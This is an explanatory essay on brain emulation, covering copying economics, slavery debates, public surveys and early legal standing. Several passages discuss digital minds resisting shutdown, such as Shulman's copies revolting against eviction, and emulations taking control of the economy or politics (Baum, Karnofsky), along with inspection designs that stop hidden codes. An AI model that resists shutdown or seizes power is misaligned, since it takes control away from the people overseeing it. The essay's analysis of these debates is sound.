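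If AI already does most work better and more cheaply, the first developer may also keep its lead because nobody else wants to spend tens of billions of dollars on emulation. A company emulating three rich clients who want to survive death could then keep its monopoly for decades without threatening anyone. But the clients would suffer if it raised its prices or went bankrupt, because no other company could run them.

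At today's prices, the most likely pattern seems to be a few rivals, provided that governments care about emulation at all. Miller expected them to care early. He imagined a group spending $300 million to rent roughly $3 billion worth of computers for about a thousand off-peak hours. Its emulation might need ten seconds to think what a human thinks in one. It would be useless as a worker, but everyone would see that costs would fall, and governments would start spending trillions to win the race. He feared a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would prefer that both go slowly, but each would be better off taking risks whatever the other did.

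Hanson objected that Miller, Shulman and Yudkowsky were all assuming that people would act as if they were in a total war. He said countries would adopt emulation for profit, as they do other technologies that lower costs, unlike nuclear weapons, which are good only for war. Shulman denied thinking that peace was impossible. He said that a race for a prize that one side could keep requires either treaties with inspections or trust in the leader's motives, and he preferred treaties.

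Shulman later proposed joint inspection teams for this situation, made up of copies from each country. He suggests running each team inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. Every member could raise the alarm independently, and all messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. Both sides would already need to have emulations, so this can't prevent the race to make the first ones. Until there was a treaty, rivals would also have good reason to isolate their emulations, because an engineer who knew how the emulations worked would be a security risk whenever she talked to someone outside.

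Broad access would give emulations the most freedom, since one that disliked its host could move to another. But publishing the method would not be enough to create broad access, because few people could afford to run an emulation as long as each one needs 20,000 GPUs.

If hardware did become cheap, Hanson hoped for free emulations that borrow or rent their computers and lose them if they can't pay. Shulman thought this would be unstable. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in one programming language. A new language makes them less valuable, and a rival called Bob has already learned it. The Alices know the company will soon switch them off. Shulman questioned whether they would accept this without resisting, when many other emulations feared the same fate and might join them in a revolt.

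He concluded that if emulations won't accept eviction, they will sooner or later take the property of the humans who own the computers. But if their owners can control them well enough to prevent that, he argued, a government could use the same control to build an obedient army and rule the world. Hanson answered that hunters could not have imagined how farming life would work, that farmers could not have imagined industrial life, and that each new way of life seemed immoral at first to people used to the old one. He added that the groups that adopted each new way of life did so well that the others eventually joined them or were displaced.

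That reply is not very comforting to anyone who expects to be displaced, but Shulman's dilemma is also too simple. People often obey a court ruling they hate, even one that takes away their home, and many of them would still refuse to fire on a crowd. Similarly, an emulation might accept that its life ends when its money runs out but refuse to help conquer another country. The danger is greatest if developers select for obedience in general, and a developer that wants emulations to accept displacement without resisting has an obvious reason to do so.

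## How quickly would copying make the typical emulation unlike ordinary people?

Competition for work could change the typical emulation as much as a developer's deliberate selection for obedience, even if nobody intended it, because employers would pay for more copies of some people than of others. How quickly this happened would depend on wages, hardware prices and the law. Nobody has ever copied a worker, so the evidence consists of economic arguments, comparisons with history and hypothetical examples.

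### Copying until the wage falls too low

In Hanson's 1994 essay, each time an emulated lawyer agrees to be copied, the supply of lawyers grows and the wage falls. Most emulations stop agreeing at some point, but the one willing to work for the least continues. The wage ends up near the lowest that this emulation will accept, lawyers who want more leave the trade, and copies of one person do much of the work. Hanson thinks a few such emulations are enough to lower the wage this far, as long as they can't conspire to keep it up.

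Suppose a trade employs 1,000 people at $100,000 a year, and the wage falls with the square root of the number of workers, N:

wage = $100,000 · √(1,000/N)

If one emulation agrees to be copied for work that pays each copy $20,000, including the rent on its hardware, copying continues until there are 25,000 workers. Even if all thousand original workers stayed on at a fifth of their old pay, 96% of the workers would be copies of one person. Total pay in the trade would rise from $100 million to $500 million, which fits Hanson's expectation that total wealth grows while wages fall.

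Small differences in the wage an emulation will accept decide which family keeps the trade. If a second emulation insists on $25,000, its family can share the trade until there are 16,000 workers. After that, the first emulation makes more copies and the second family has to leave. Hanson points out that these wages are for work done, not for time spent. An emulation that did twice as much work on the same hardware could ask for $40,000 and still compete, so copying favours high ability as well as low wage demands.

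The more people developers scan, the more unusual the most-copied emulation is likely to be. The least demanding of a thousand volunteers, for example, will probably be further from average than the least demanding of ten. Broad access to scanning would therefore make the population more varied at first, but possibly less ordinary after emulations compete.

This kind of selection also happens among biological humans, but slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group whose families averaged nine children for a century. If such a group began as one person in a thousand and kept all its children, while everyone else's numbers held steady, it would need over a century to become half the population. An emulation could fill the invented trade in about 15 doublings, or 15 months at one doubling a month.

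Fast copying requires cheap hardware. While one emulation costs $350 million a year to run, nobody can profit from copying a worker who earns $100,000 a year. If the price of computing halved every three years, the yearly cost would reach $100,000 after about 35 years and $20,000 after another seven, and copying would spread during those seven years. If hardware were already cheap when the first emulation worked, only practical delays would slow copying. Hanson lists some of these, such as finding lenders, building the machines and learning each job from co-workers.

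### Taxes, caps and cheaper machines

The same formula shows how rules or rivals would change the outcome.

| Change to the example | Workers | Wage | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | $20,000 | Almost entirely copies of one person |
| Yearly tax of $20,000 on each copy | 6,250 | $40,000 | Mostly copies of one person |
| Yearly tax of $50,000 on each copy | about 2,040 | $70,000 | Half copies, half the original workers, if they accept the lower wage |
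| At most 100 copies of anyone, with ten willing emulations | 2,000 | about $70,700 | Half copies of ten people, half the original workers |
| No new scans after the first ten people, the least demanding of whom accepts $50,000 | 4,000 | $50,000 | Mostly copies of that person |
| No licences for emulations | 1,000 | $100,000 | The original workers |
| AI does the work for $10,000 | the equivalent of 100,000 | $10,000 | Almost entirely AI |

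A modest tax reduces the number of copies but does little to increase variety. Because it raises money, Hanson advises politicians to tax emulations and copying instead of banning them. With the $50,000 tax, about 1,040 copies would pay $52 million a year. The original workers would lose a total of $30 million, so the government could compensate them fully with $22 million left over. Hanson admits that such a tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich, if each copy counts as a person. He also notes that governments often fail to identify the losers from a change.

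Limiting the number of copies of each person preserves variety better than closing scanning to newcomers, because no one person's copies can fill a trade. Closing scanning makes the most-copied person less extreme, but it also makes the early choice of whom to scan permanent.

If AI can do the work more cheaply than emulations, employers will have no reason to copy an emulation, however low a wage it accepts. This seems the most likely case, since AI is on course to take most jobs before emulations exist. Wages would then have little effect on what emulations are like, though developers might still copy some people more than others for other reasons.

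### What kind of person would win?

Hanson expects that, over many rounds of selection, the most successful families of emulations would be those that earn the best long-term return on everything they buy, including copies, skills and leisure. They would give up any "frills" that did not make them more productive, but he doesn't expect selection to favour poverty for its own sake. Emulations that are reluctant to copy themselves would shrink as a share of the population, and eventually so would those that copy themselves wildly because they enjoy having many copies.

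He expects the same process to change attitudes to risk. Suppose a venture is equally likely to triple a family's stake or lose it. A family that stakes everything each time has about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten rounds. One that stakes a quarter of its wealth each time grows about 6% a round in the long run. Selection would favour families that readily risk individual copies but never the whole family.

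The desire for children may be the hardest value to change, according to Hanson. Early developers could not create a baby's brain from scratch, or make a scanned child's brain develop properly. Even once they could, a child would be a poor investment compared with a copy of a trained adult. An emulation that badly wanted to raise children would tend to be outcompeted by one that didn't.

At first, selection can only choose among the people developers have scanned. After that, Hanson says, change can go only as fast as people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Suppose that in each year of experience, a family of copies finds one member willing to work for 5% less than the others and makes its next workers from that copy. The family's lowest acceptable wage would halve in about 14 years of experience, which would take five days of outside time at a thousand times human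 speed.

### The typical emulation in The Age of Em

In the book, Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive copy families, whose members are about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects them to be workaholics who perhaps work 12 hours of each day they experience, and who flatter their bosses more and criticise them less than people do now. He also expects them to tend to be married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and calm, because he thinks such people are more productive. Most would calmly accept the ending of short-lived copies. In his chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he adds that they would identify more with their team than with their individual personalities.

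Some of these traits come from selection and others from poverty. Hanson told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that farming societies controlled people through religion and pressure to conform, and that these pressures weakened as people grew rich enough to resist them. He expects wages near subsistence to bring them back. If so, even unselected emulations would become more conventional once they were poor.

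His prediction about religion is one of his weaker ones. In the survey by Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, people who believed in an afterlife approved less of mind uploading, so the first people scanned may be less religious than average. If hardly any devout people volunteer, selection can't favour them as workers.

Whether the typical emulation is a workaholic depends on whether one counts the hours that emulations live through or the hours that they remember. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) describes a plumber who starts each day by making a thousand copies of himself. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor spends the rest of the day at leisure. He remembers an easy life of two hours' work a day, although more than 99% of the waking time that he and his copies experience is work.

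All of this concerns a settled economy. In the same talk Hanson says he is describing the world after the transition, "once things have settled down a bit", and he told Fitch that he chose the settled state because it should be easier to understand. He says much less about the transition:

- The first emulations would come from productive people in occupations with many customers, such as software engineers and lawyers. There is too little demand for chief executives.
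- They would also be willing to accept a destructive scan, known to the first companies, and living somewhere that allowed it.
- Developers would switch "very quickly" to younger people, because a 50-year-old at the peak of a career may be too inflexible for the new world.
- Emulations would at first be worse at physical jobs, so programmers would have more to fear from them than janitors would.

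Hanson says in the talk that emulations would stay within the usual range of human features but would not be representative of people in general. Copying alone could soon make the typical emulation an unusual person, but still one you might have met. A mind unlike any human's would require editing or a great deal of unusual experience.

### Could selection remove what people value?

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, disputes the comforting idea that evolution, having produced minds and culture, will go on producing things worth having. He does not predict disaster, but he wants people to be less confident that things will turn out well, and he describes two ways they might not.

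In one scenario, emulations learn to split minds into modules and rent the ones they need. An emulation rents an arithmetic module for its accounts, then a language module, and finally an executive module to make its decisions. Competitors outdo the emulations that keep doing everything themselves. The economy could end up rich and complex with no conscious beings in it.

In the other, workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life enjoyable. Humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting survived because they helped our ancestors, or at least did them little harm. Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will help in future. The fittest way of life might be constant dull work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

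Art and play may serve as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is hard to grow, so it is good evidence that the bird is healthy, and a witty poem may be similar evidence of a poet's abilities. Bostrom gives three reasons not to count on showing off to preserve art and play among emulations. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, whom emulations don't need to reproduce. Auditors might measure an emulation's abilities directly. And some displays, such as macho posturing, aren't worth keeping anyway.

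He also explains why refusing to create such workers wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Some people alive now would upload themselves, make many copies and give up leisure to get ahead. If they are among the originals, selection would spread their traits. He therefore proposes changing which traits succeed, by taxing harmful ways of life and subsidising valuable ones. But places that did this would be outcompeted by places that didn't, so he concludes that the rules would have to apply worldwide.

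Renting modules requires engineers to know how to take minds apart. They could make the first emulations without knowing this, so that danger would come later. A life of nothing but work is more relevant to the transition because it requires only copying and competition. Bostrom accepts that emulations with ordinary tastes might remain as numerous as before while becoming a smaller share of the total. In the invented trade, a thousand leisure-loving workers would be only 4% of the workforce even if none of them left. Bostrom would still count that as a great loss, because the workaholics would use resources that others could have enjoyed more.

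### Would owners choose docile workers and force them to work?

Caplan thinks owners would mostly decide which emulations to copy. On Econlib, he predicts that most emulations would in practice be slaves and would have "little human personality". He expects that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would let owners treat them as they liked. An owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, threaten them with death, and see how much they achieved. The owner could then demand as much from every other copy and punish any that fell short.

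He explains that slave owners sometimes offered rewards as well as threats because they didn't know how much a slave could do. An owner who guessed wrong might set an impossible quota and ruin good workers by punishing them for missing it. In a second exchange on Econlib (2016), he argues that owners would know emulations' abilities much better, so they could rely more on terror. His main example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists feared execution and produced a bomb quickly.

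Docile emulations would cost their owners even less, because an owner doesn't have to spend anything on frightening a worker who never resists. Caplan (2016) makes this point and notes that slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", whereas an owner of emulations could copy a docile person. He thinks emulations would not really be conscious, and if they aren't, he considers this a great outcome for humans.

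Hanson replied after reading some of the economic literature on slavery. Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* distinguishes full control, in which an owner uses pain to force particular actions, from looser arrangements, such as letting a slave keep some earnings or work off a debt. Full control suited rowing galleys and picking cotton. It works badly in complex jobs, where initiative matters and sabotage is easy, and Hanson expects most emulations to have such jobs. He adds that slaves have usually been a minority, at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South.

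Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. The figure for the US South is certainly too low, since about a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved in 1860. The Soviet example is also weak, because the scientists had stolen American designs to work from and many of them wanted their country to have the bomb, so it is hard to say how much fear contributed.

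Hanson's best economic argument against enslaving emulations is that low wages would leave little profit in it. Suppose hardware costs $15,000 a year for each worker in the invented trade. When the wage has fallen to $20,000, an owner who pays a copy nothing saves $5,000, and the cost of supervision could use up most of that. But while the wage is still near $100,000, the owner saves about $85,000. Forced labour would therefore be most profitable, and Hanson's argument weakest, during the transition, after hardware has become cheaper than human workers but before copying has brought wages down.

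Supervision would also be easiest then. Peter McCluskey, an Econlib reader, pointed out that an owner who checks on very fast workers once a day would leave them unsupervised for three or four years of their own time. Workers running at human speed would be unsupervised for only a day.

In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned must either volunteer in the expectation of decent treatment or be killed against their will. This gives a developer that needs volunteers a reason to behave well at the start. It gives less protection to someone already in cryonic storage, or to a copy made ten years later. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive emulation could make up a whole sector of slaves.

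Hanson and Caplan also tried to measure how much docility matters. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* Caplan judged them about 80% wrong. Hanson counted 63% from the same comments, and said half of that came from Caplan's assumption that emulations would be like robots, with no quarrels, excuses or families of their own.

Hanson and Fitch disagree less about obedience than this suggests. Hanson told Fitch that schools and large organisations already reward conformity, and that he expects this to continue among emulations. He rejects only the idea that docile workers would lack a personality. He is probably right for the early years, because owners would have to choose from the people who had been willing to be scanned, and even the most obedient good lawyer among them would have friends, opinions and a favourite kind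 of music.

### Would competition stop at recognisably human workers?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* that owners who can edit emulations would not be limited to selecting from the people available. Hanson expects tweaks that suppress sexual desire, and Alexander thinks owners would go much further. They could give every worker the effects of a stimulant such as Adderall in just the parts of the brain where it helps. If a worker became addicted or damaged, the owner could restore a saved copy. Owners might also control the brain's reward system directly, so that a worker felt pleasure only when it did its task. Alexander considers this worse than slavery, because the worker would never want anything else. He expects such emulations to be "effectively inhuman".

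In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that human habits are more useful than they look. He says breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses, and love and friendship help people work together. His example is Alexander, who has a demanding full-time job, also writes long essays, and would probably not achieve more if he took drugs to forget about sex. A reader replied that if an edit cut a worker's computing needs by only 10% without affecting the work, the edited worker's copies could take over an industry.

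Rats will press a lever for hours to stimulate the reward regions of their brains, so Alexander's worry has some basis. But pressing a lever is a simple task. An owner who rewarded an emulated lawyer this way for each finished contract might get many bad contracts. When work is hard to judge, owners would have reason to preserve the worker's curiosity and conscience.

Cost would delay the more ambitious edits. At present prices, testing one tweak by comparing 100 edited copies with 100 unedited ones for a month would cost about $5.8 billion. Researchers could do early tests on emulated mice, but they couldn't learn from a mouse whether an edit harms legal judgement. Once hardware was a thousand times cheaper, the same trial would cost about $5.8 million, and a large employer could afford many of them. Hanson is therefore more likely to be right about the first emulations, and Alexander about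 those made after decades of falling prices.

### Would regulation come first?

Hanson estimates that a mature emulation economy would double in size every month. In his first review on Econlib, Caplan also objects that zoning, other regulations and scarce resources would prevent anything like this, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the annual growth rate. Slower growth would mean fewer new computers, and so fewer copies. Hanson answers that regulation will probably delay the emulation economy, but that people eventually overcame similar obstacles to farming and industry.

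Both could be right, since rapid change could follow even a long delay. Some rules would also affect wages directly, such as the minimum wage for emulations that another Econlib reader expected people to demand. With a minimum of $60,000, the invented trade would employ about 2,800 workers instead of 25,000. Employers would still prefer the most productive copies, but they couldn't favor those willing to work for less than the minimum.

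Hanson warns in his book that controlling copying worldwide would require surveillance that is hard to manage. This would be much easier while emulations can run only in large data centres. Even then, if one government acted alone, foreign firms could sell the work of untaxed copies into its country over the internet. So rules on copying would be easiest to enforce in the first years, when there are few copies and voters may see little need for such rules.

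### How long could emulations remain ordinary?

The first emulations won't be a representative sample of the public under any of these conditions, but they could still have recognisably human wants, friendships and limits. The table shows estimates of how long the typical emulation might stay that way. These are rough because they depend on the invented trade and the assumed fall in hardware prices.

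| Condition | Outside time | Experienced time |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work more cheaply | No limit set by wages | No limit set by wages |
| Strict limits on copying and editing | As long as governments enforce them | The same at human speed, longer if faster |
| No limits, and hardware is the last requirement to arrive | About 35 to 42 years | The same at human speed, 175 to 210 years at five times |
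| No limits, and hardware is already cheap | One or two years | One or two years at human speed, 1,000 to 2,000 at a thousand times |
| One owner copies a chosen person from the start | Possibly none | Possibly none |

The last row allows for an owner that deliberately picks someone extreme. If a state copied one loyal officer a hundred times, its emulations would be very unrepresentative on the first day, though the officer might be quite ordinary in other ways.

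In the row for cheap hardware, outsiders would have only a year or two to notice the change and pass laws against it. Fast emulations would experience that period as far longer, giving them more time to change through experience as well as selection. Hanson expects the whole settled era he describes to last only a year or two of outside time, so on his view most of the emulations' history would happen faster than a legislature could respond.

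The long period in the third row seems more likely than the short one if emulation arrives soon, because hardware is expensive. It becomes less likely with every decade of delay. But the first row may well apply whether emulation arrives soon or late. If AI has already taken the jobs, people would mostly run emulations to continue a life, to study a brain or to have a particular person's company, and these are all reasons to keep the emulation like its original.

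## Would other people accept them?

Someone who pays to run an emulation because they want that person's companionship has presumably accepted it already. The emulation's relatives, old colleagues and neighbours may not have. Researchers have measured how people react to stories about uploading and how much they care about digital copies of human brains. None of the participants had met an emulation, so their answers are first reactions to an idea.

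### Judging a man who uploads himself

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people in total. The participants were 268 Americans recruited online, two groups of visitors to a public library in Finland (160 and 221 people), and 303 Finnish students. Everyone read and judged a story about a scientist who uploads his own mind, much like the story in the team's later survey. Tiny machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's workings to a computer, and his body collapses.

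In all four studies, people who cared a lot about moral purity, which includes chastity and decency, condemned the scientist more, and science fiction fans approved of him more. In two of the studies, people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters also condemned him more. Laakasuo told PsyPost that his group keeps finding this link but "cannot make heads or tails" of it.

The details of the story had little measurable effect on approval. In one study, approval did not differ detectably whether the scientist moved his mind into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In another, it made no difference whether his heart stopped or kept beating. Each version had only about 40 to 55 readers, so the team could have missed moderate differences.

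People with a greater fear of death approved more of the scientist, which suggests that they saw uploading as a way to survive. The paper also reports that people who condemned suicide were more approving, but this result is doubtful. The paper describes high scores on its suicide scale as meaning acceptance of suicide, which would reverse the finding. The link also disappeared once the team accounted for participants' other moral views.

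Most participants were not revolted. On average, they rated the scientist's actions just under 3 out of 7 for being disgusting or "dirty". Purity, sexual disgust and interest in science fiction together explained only about 9% of the differences among the students, so these traits would not predict well how any one relative would react.

The researchers also asked people to judge what the scientist did, but not to say how they would treat him afterwards. His sister, for example, might think he had been reckless and still call him regularly.

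### Concern for a copied brain

In late 2021, the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveyed 1,232 US adults for the first wave of its *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. Respondents rated their moral concern for various kinds of AI on a five-point scale, and "exact digital copies of human brains" averaged 3.33.

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) repeated the survey with 1,169 adults, asking about eleven kinds of AI, including language algorithms, personal assistants, companion robots, factory robots and copies of animals. Concern for human brain copies differed significantly from concern for each of the other ten. But when respondents rated how socially connected each kind of AI was to humans, brain copies did not differ significantly from language algorithms, personal assistants or human-like companion robots. People seem to think that a copied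 brain deserves more consideration than a chatbot but is no more socially connected to humans.

The most recent published wave is from late 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared 1,099 adults from a nationally representative sample with 1,510 from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Average concern across all kinds of AI was 2.94 in the representative sample and 2.51 in the Prolific sample. Differences in age, politics, income and experience with AI explained almost none of this gap. This is a reason for caution about the uploading studies too, since their participants were all volunteers.

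In the representative sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. People who support a ban could still treat an emulation kindly, just as someone can oppose human cloning and be kind to a cloned child. In the first wave, 82% agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who would deliberately cause them pain. The 2024 respondents also had little experience of AI, as only 29% of the representative sample had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI.

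### What experts expect of the public

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. The median respondent gave an 88% chance that a brain simulation could in principle have experiences, compared with 70% for a machine-learning system such as a language model. But the median estimate of the chance that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation was only 15%.

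For questions about the public, Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecasts for ten years after its creation were that

- 60% of citizens would believe that digital minds exist;
- 50% would want basic protection from harm for them;
- 30% would want them to have civil rights as well;
- there would be a 37.5% chance that their rights were among the five most contentious issues in US politics.

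Caviola and Saad warn that people who already take digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part. The forecasts also aren't directly about emulations, but they do suggest that people would have been arguing about whether AI systems have feelings long before the first emulation arrived. If people had decided by then that AI systems do have feelings, they would probably believe the same of an emulation. An emulation would have to persuade anyone who thought AI systems only imitate feelings that it was different.

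Several respondents expected companies to train AI systems not to claim experiences, because such claims might alarm customers or regulators. An emulation would have an advantage in claiming to be conscious, because it would start out with its original's lifelong belief that it was. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, the writer Holden Karnofsky doubts that any argument could convince a digital copy of him that it wasn't conscious. A developer that wanted to stop an emulation from saying it was conscious would have to edit it, threaten it or keep it away from the public.

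### Family, colleagues and strangers

Karnofsky thinks you could have the same relationship with an emulation as with anyone you never meet in person. It could write emails, make video calls and hold a job. He imagines emulations exchanging news with the people they came from and working for the company that copied them. He assumes that scanning is cheap and harmless, and admits that his story is somewhat optimistic.

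Unless scanning destroys the brain, the original will have to get used to someone who knows every secret they had on the day of the scan. Friends will have to decide how to treat each of them, and Hanson asks which copies one should send Christmas cards to. Most participants in De Freitas and Rips's first experiment thought that only the living original was the same person, so friends would probably treat the emulation as a newcomer. That would hurt the emulation, because it would remember those friendships as well as the original did.

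A husband or wife might have the hardest time accepting an emulation. Suppose a man is preserved at 60 and his emulation starts 25 years later. He remembers his wife at 58, and she is now 83. He wants to finish a conversation that feels to him like last week's, but she has buried him, mourned him and perhaps married someone else. Even if she is delighted to hear his voice, she may not want to be his wife again. If the emulation started within a year, they would have less to catch up on, but she would still be grieving when she met it.

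The man's daughter was 30 when he died and is now 55, only five years younger than he feels. He might offer her advice that suited her at 30. A daughter who was four when he died would barely remember him, so shared memories would do little to help her accept him. His children might also disagree about whether the emulation was their father, and those who had inherited his money would have a financial reason to say it wasn't.

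Former colleagues would have an easier start, since many already work with people they see only on a screen. The emulation would remember their old projects and jokes. But if the employer could run a second copy, colleagues might fear for their jobs, and they would be careful about criticizing the boss around it.

Strangers would have no memories of the original to compare with the emulation. They would see a face and hear a voice, and an ordinary AI program can produce both. An emulation that telephoned a bank and gave its original's name would sound no different from a fraud. In the first years, it would need somebody the bank already trusted to vouch for it.

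### Reasons to trust it, and reasons not to

A known name helps because people who know that the original paid her debts and kept her promises have some reason to expect the same of her emulation. The name is weaker evidence if the original was famous, since an imitator could learn a lot about her from interviews and published letters.

Private memories are harder to fake. A friend could ask what the two of them argued about on a train in 1998. A correct answer suggests that the emulation came from the right brain, but any copy from the same scan could give it, including a stolen one. To tell copies apart, the friend and the emulation could agree on a password after the copying. That would work against a thief, but not against an operator who overheard it.

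Long-term friendships are probably the best evidence. Someone who talks to an emulation every week can notice if it stops asking about the children or starts praising the company that runs it. The friend can also tell other people, so a developer that wanted the public to trust its emulations would have a reason to let them keep friends who don't work for it.

Several features of an emulation's life would work against trust:

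- **Its face.** Conscious control over its expressions may matter less than it seems, since experiments have found that people detect lies only slightly better than chance anyway. But people rely on faces, and a wife who knew that her husband could choose his smile might stop enjoying it.
- **Its copies.** A friend who confides in one emulation may wonder whether an earlier save or another copy will be talking to someone else. In business, copies could also increase trust. Hanson thinks that large numbers of standardised workers might have an advantage in building a reputation. A client who has dealt with one honest copy has learned something about all of them, though one scandal would damage them all too.
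- **Its owner.** The operator can listen to every call, and could punish the emulation for what it said. If a father tells his daughter that he is happy and that she should renew the contract, she can't be sure that he is speaking freely.

Who owns the emulation is probably the most serious problem, because it affects everything the emulation says. A family could ask for an independent host, or for an outside inspector who checks whether anyone has recorded calls or edited the emulation. Neither would help much if the inspector depended on the developer for access.

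### Would living together keep the peace?

Hanson expected a hostile reaction. He wrote in 1994 that voters who get very upset about genetic modification or competition from foreign workers would react far more strongly to "machine-people" with strange values. He advised integrating emulations as fully as possible.

He answers the fear of a violent takeover by asking what would happen if short people rose up tonight and killed all the tall people. He says many groups could seize power if they coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people know that blond people might be killed next and that nobody could say where the killing would end, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, as when neighbouring countries go to war, ethnic minorities rebel against governments run by other groups, or slaves rise against their owners.

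He therefore wants emulations to lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. Treating them as property or taxing them unusually heavily would be especially unwise. Avoiding heavy taxes would limit how far governments could follow his other suggestion of taxing copies.

The historical evidence is mixed. Groups sometimes live apart because they have already fought, so separation can be a result of violence as well as a cause. Integration has also failed to prevent violence. Before the 1994 genocide, Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda lived in the same villages, spoke the same language and often married one another. Friendship between groups probably makes violence less likely, but it offers little protection once a government or militia organises the killing.

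The comparison between emulations and short people is also imperfect. Short people have little in common except their height, so they would soon quarrel. Ten thousand copies of one person would share a childhood and a character, and might not expect to turn on one another next. Short people can also have tall friends, while emulations running at a thousand times human speed would find it hard to have friends outside their own machines.

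### Losing power peacefully

The risk researcher Seth Baum raises a different objection in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* Because emulations could think fast and copy themselves, even one could become a huge population that humans couldn't keep up with. In Hanson's book, some humans live on their investments, but Baum thinks this is too optimistic. He expects emulations to take all the income, and humans to die out unless the emulations chose to support them.

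Emulations could live peacefully among biological humans as good neighbours and still win every contract and buy most of the land. Karnofsky expects emulations to become the dominant political and military force because of their numbers and speed, and thinks they would probably decide what life was like for biological humans. He expects this even in his optimistic story, where emulations have friends and employers among ordinary people.

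Hanson's 1994 answer depends on what people own. If ordinary people hold a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, their investments could gain more than their wages lose. If wages fell to a fifth of their old level and investment income rose fivefold, a household with $60,000 in wages and $12,000 from investments would still have $72,000, while a household with the same wages and no investments would drop to $12,000. Hanson suggests that people could prepare by selling part of their future wages in exchange for shares, but he admits that many might not bother and would then ask politicians to rescue them.

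Ownership protects human investors only while courts and governments respect it. If emulations had political power in proportion to their numbers, they could vote to tax those investors. If they had none, they would be the kind of excluded class that Hanson considers dangerous. Integrating emulations politically may therefore reduce the risk of revolt but make it more likely that humans lose control peacefully.

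Baum's argument is weakest for the first emulations. Even a fast emulation is no cleverer than its original, though he calls them "hypersmart", and ten of them can't take over an economy. Ordinary AI will probably have taken most jobs by then, so most people's incomes will already depend on what they own or what the state pays them. His argument is much stronger if hardware is cheap when emulation arrives, because the early years of friendly contact might then last only months. Hanson's advice has little downside while there are few emulations, and it would give people some practice before the numbers grew, but society would still have to decide who owns the computers.

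### A parent, a workforce and a secret team

An emulation of a dead parent, returned to the family, has the best chance of acceptance. The relatives knew the parent, can test the emulation's memories and may badly want it to be real. There is probably only one running copy, and it isn't competing for anyone's job. Some relatives would still object. A devout son, for example, might refuse to speak to what he saw as a copy of his father. People who believe in an afterlife tend to approve of uploading less, and Laakasuo and colleagues found the least approval among believers who also felt strongly that their own existence mattered.

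People outside the family might be polite but not very interested, and they might resent the expense. An emulation would cost $350 million a year, so the first restored parents would belong to very rich families. People who felt sorry for the emulation could still find the spending obscene.

A company's copied workers would meet much more resistance. Customers might like them, especially if every copy had the same good reputation, but displaced workers would see the same face in a hundred jobs and know that the company wanted more. People with a financial interest in the copies' work would also have a reason to believe that the copies felt nothing. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey suggested that the political left might eventually support digital minds but hesitate at first because it distrusts the technology industry, so emulated workers could lack allies among the people who usually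 defend workers.

The company could make people more likely to accept the copies by letting each one keep its own friends and speak without a manager listening. It would also have to limit the number of copies, because a town that welcomed one emulated lawyer might turn against them if there were fifty.

A state's secret team of emulations could not win acceptance, because nobody outside would know it existed. The officer's family might have held a funeral after the scan and never learned that copies of her were still working. The copies would remember her children but couldn't call them. They would have no outside friends to notice if their values changed. If a leak revealed them, they would have no public record of good conduct to point to. The public would probably first hear of them as a weapon, and foreign governments certainly would.

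By Hanson's reasoning, this is also the most dangerous arrangement, because it combines separation, forced service and access to weapons. A government could reduce the danger by telling a few relatives the truth and letting them visit. But every visitor would be a security risk, and the agencies most likely to build such a team would be the least willing to take that risk.

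## What legal standing would an early emulation have?

A relative who visited emulations that a state held in secret could do little for them unless the law let somebody complain on their behalf. No court has ruled on an emulation, but existing law covers much of what would happen to one. In an invented case, Clara, who is dying of cancer, signs a contract with a research company. The company may scan her brain after her death, start an emulation and test it for two years. In return, it promises that the emulation can leave the study at any time and that nobody will copy it without its agreement. Clara dies, the company slices and scans her brain, and an emulation wakes up remembering signing the contract.

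### Is Clara dead, and who owns the scan?

Clara is legally dead, so her marriage is over and her heirs inherit. Most American states follow a model law from 1981, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, under which people are dead when their circulation and breathing, or all the functions of their brain, have stopped irreversibly. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that emulation can be a form of survival, like waking from a coma. Clara's emulation might therefore argue that nothing had stopped irreversibly. A court would almost certainly disagree, because the legal test concerns her body, and her brain has been cut into slices.

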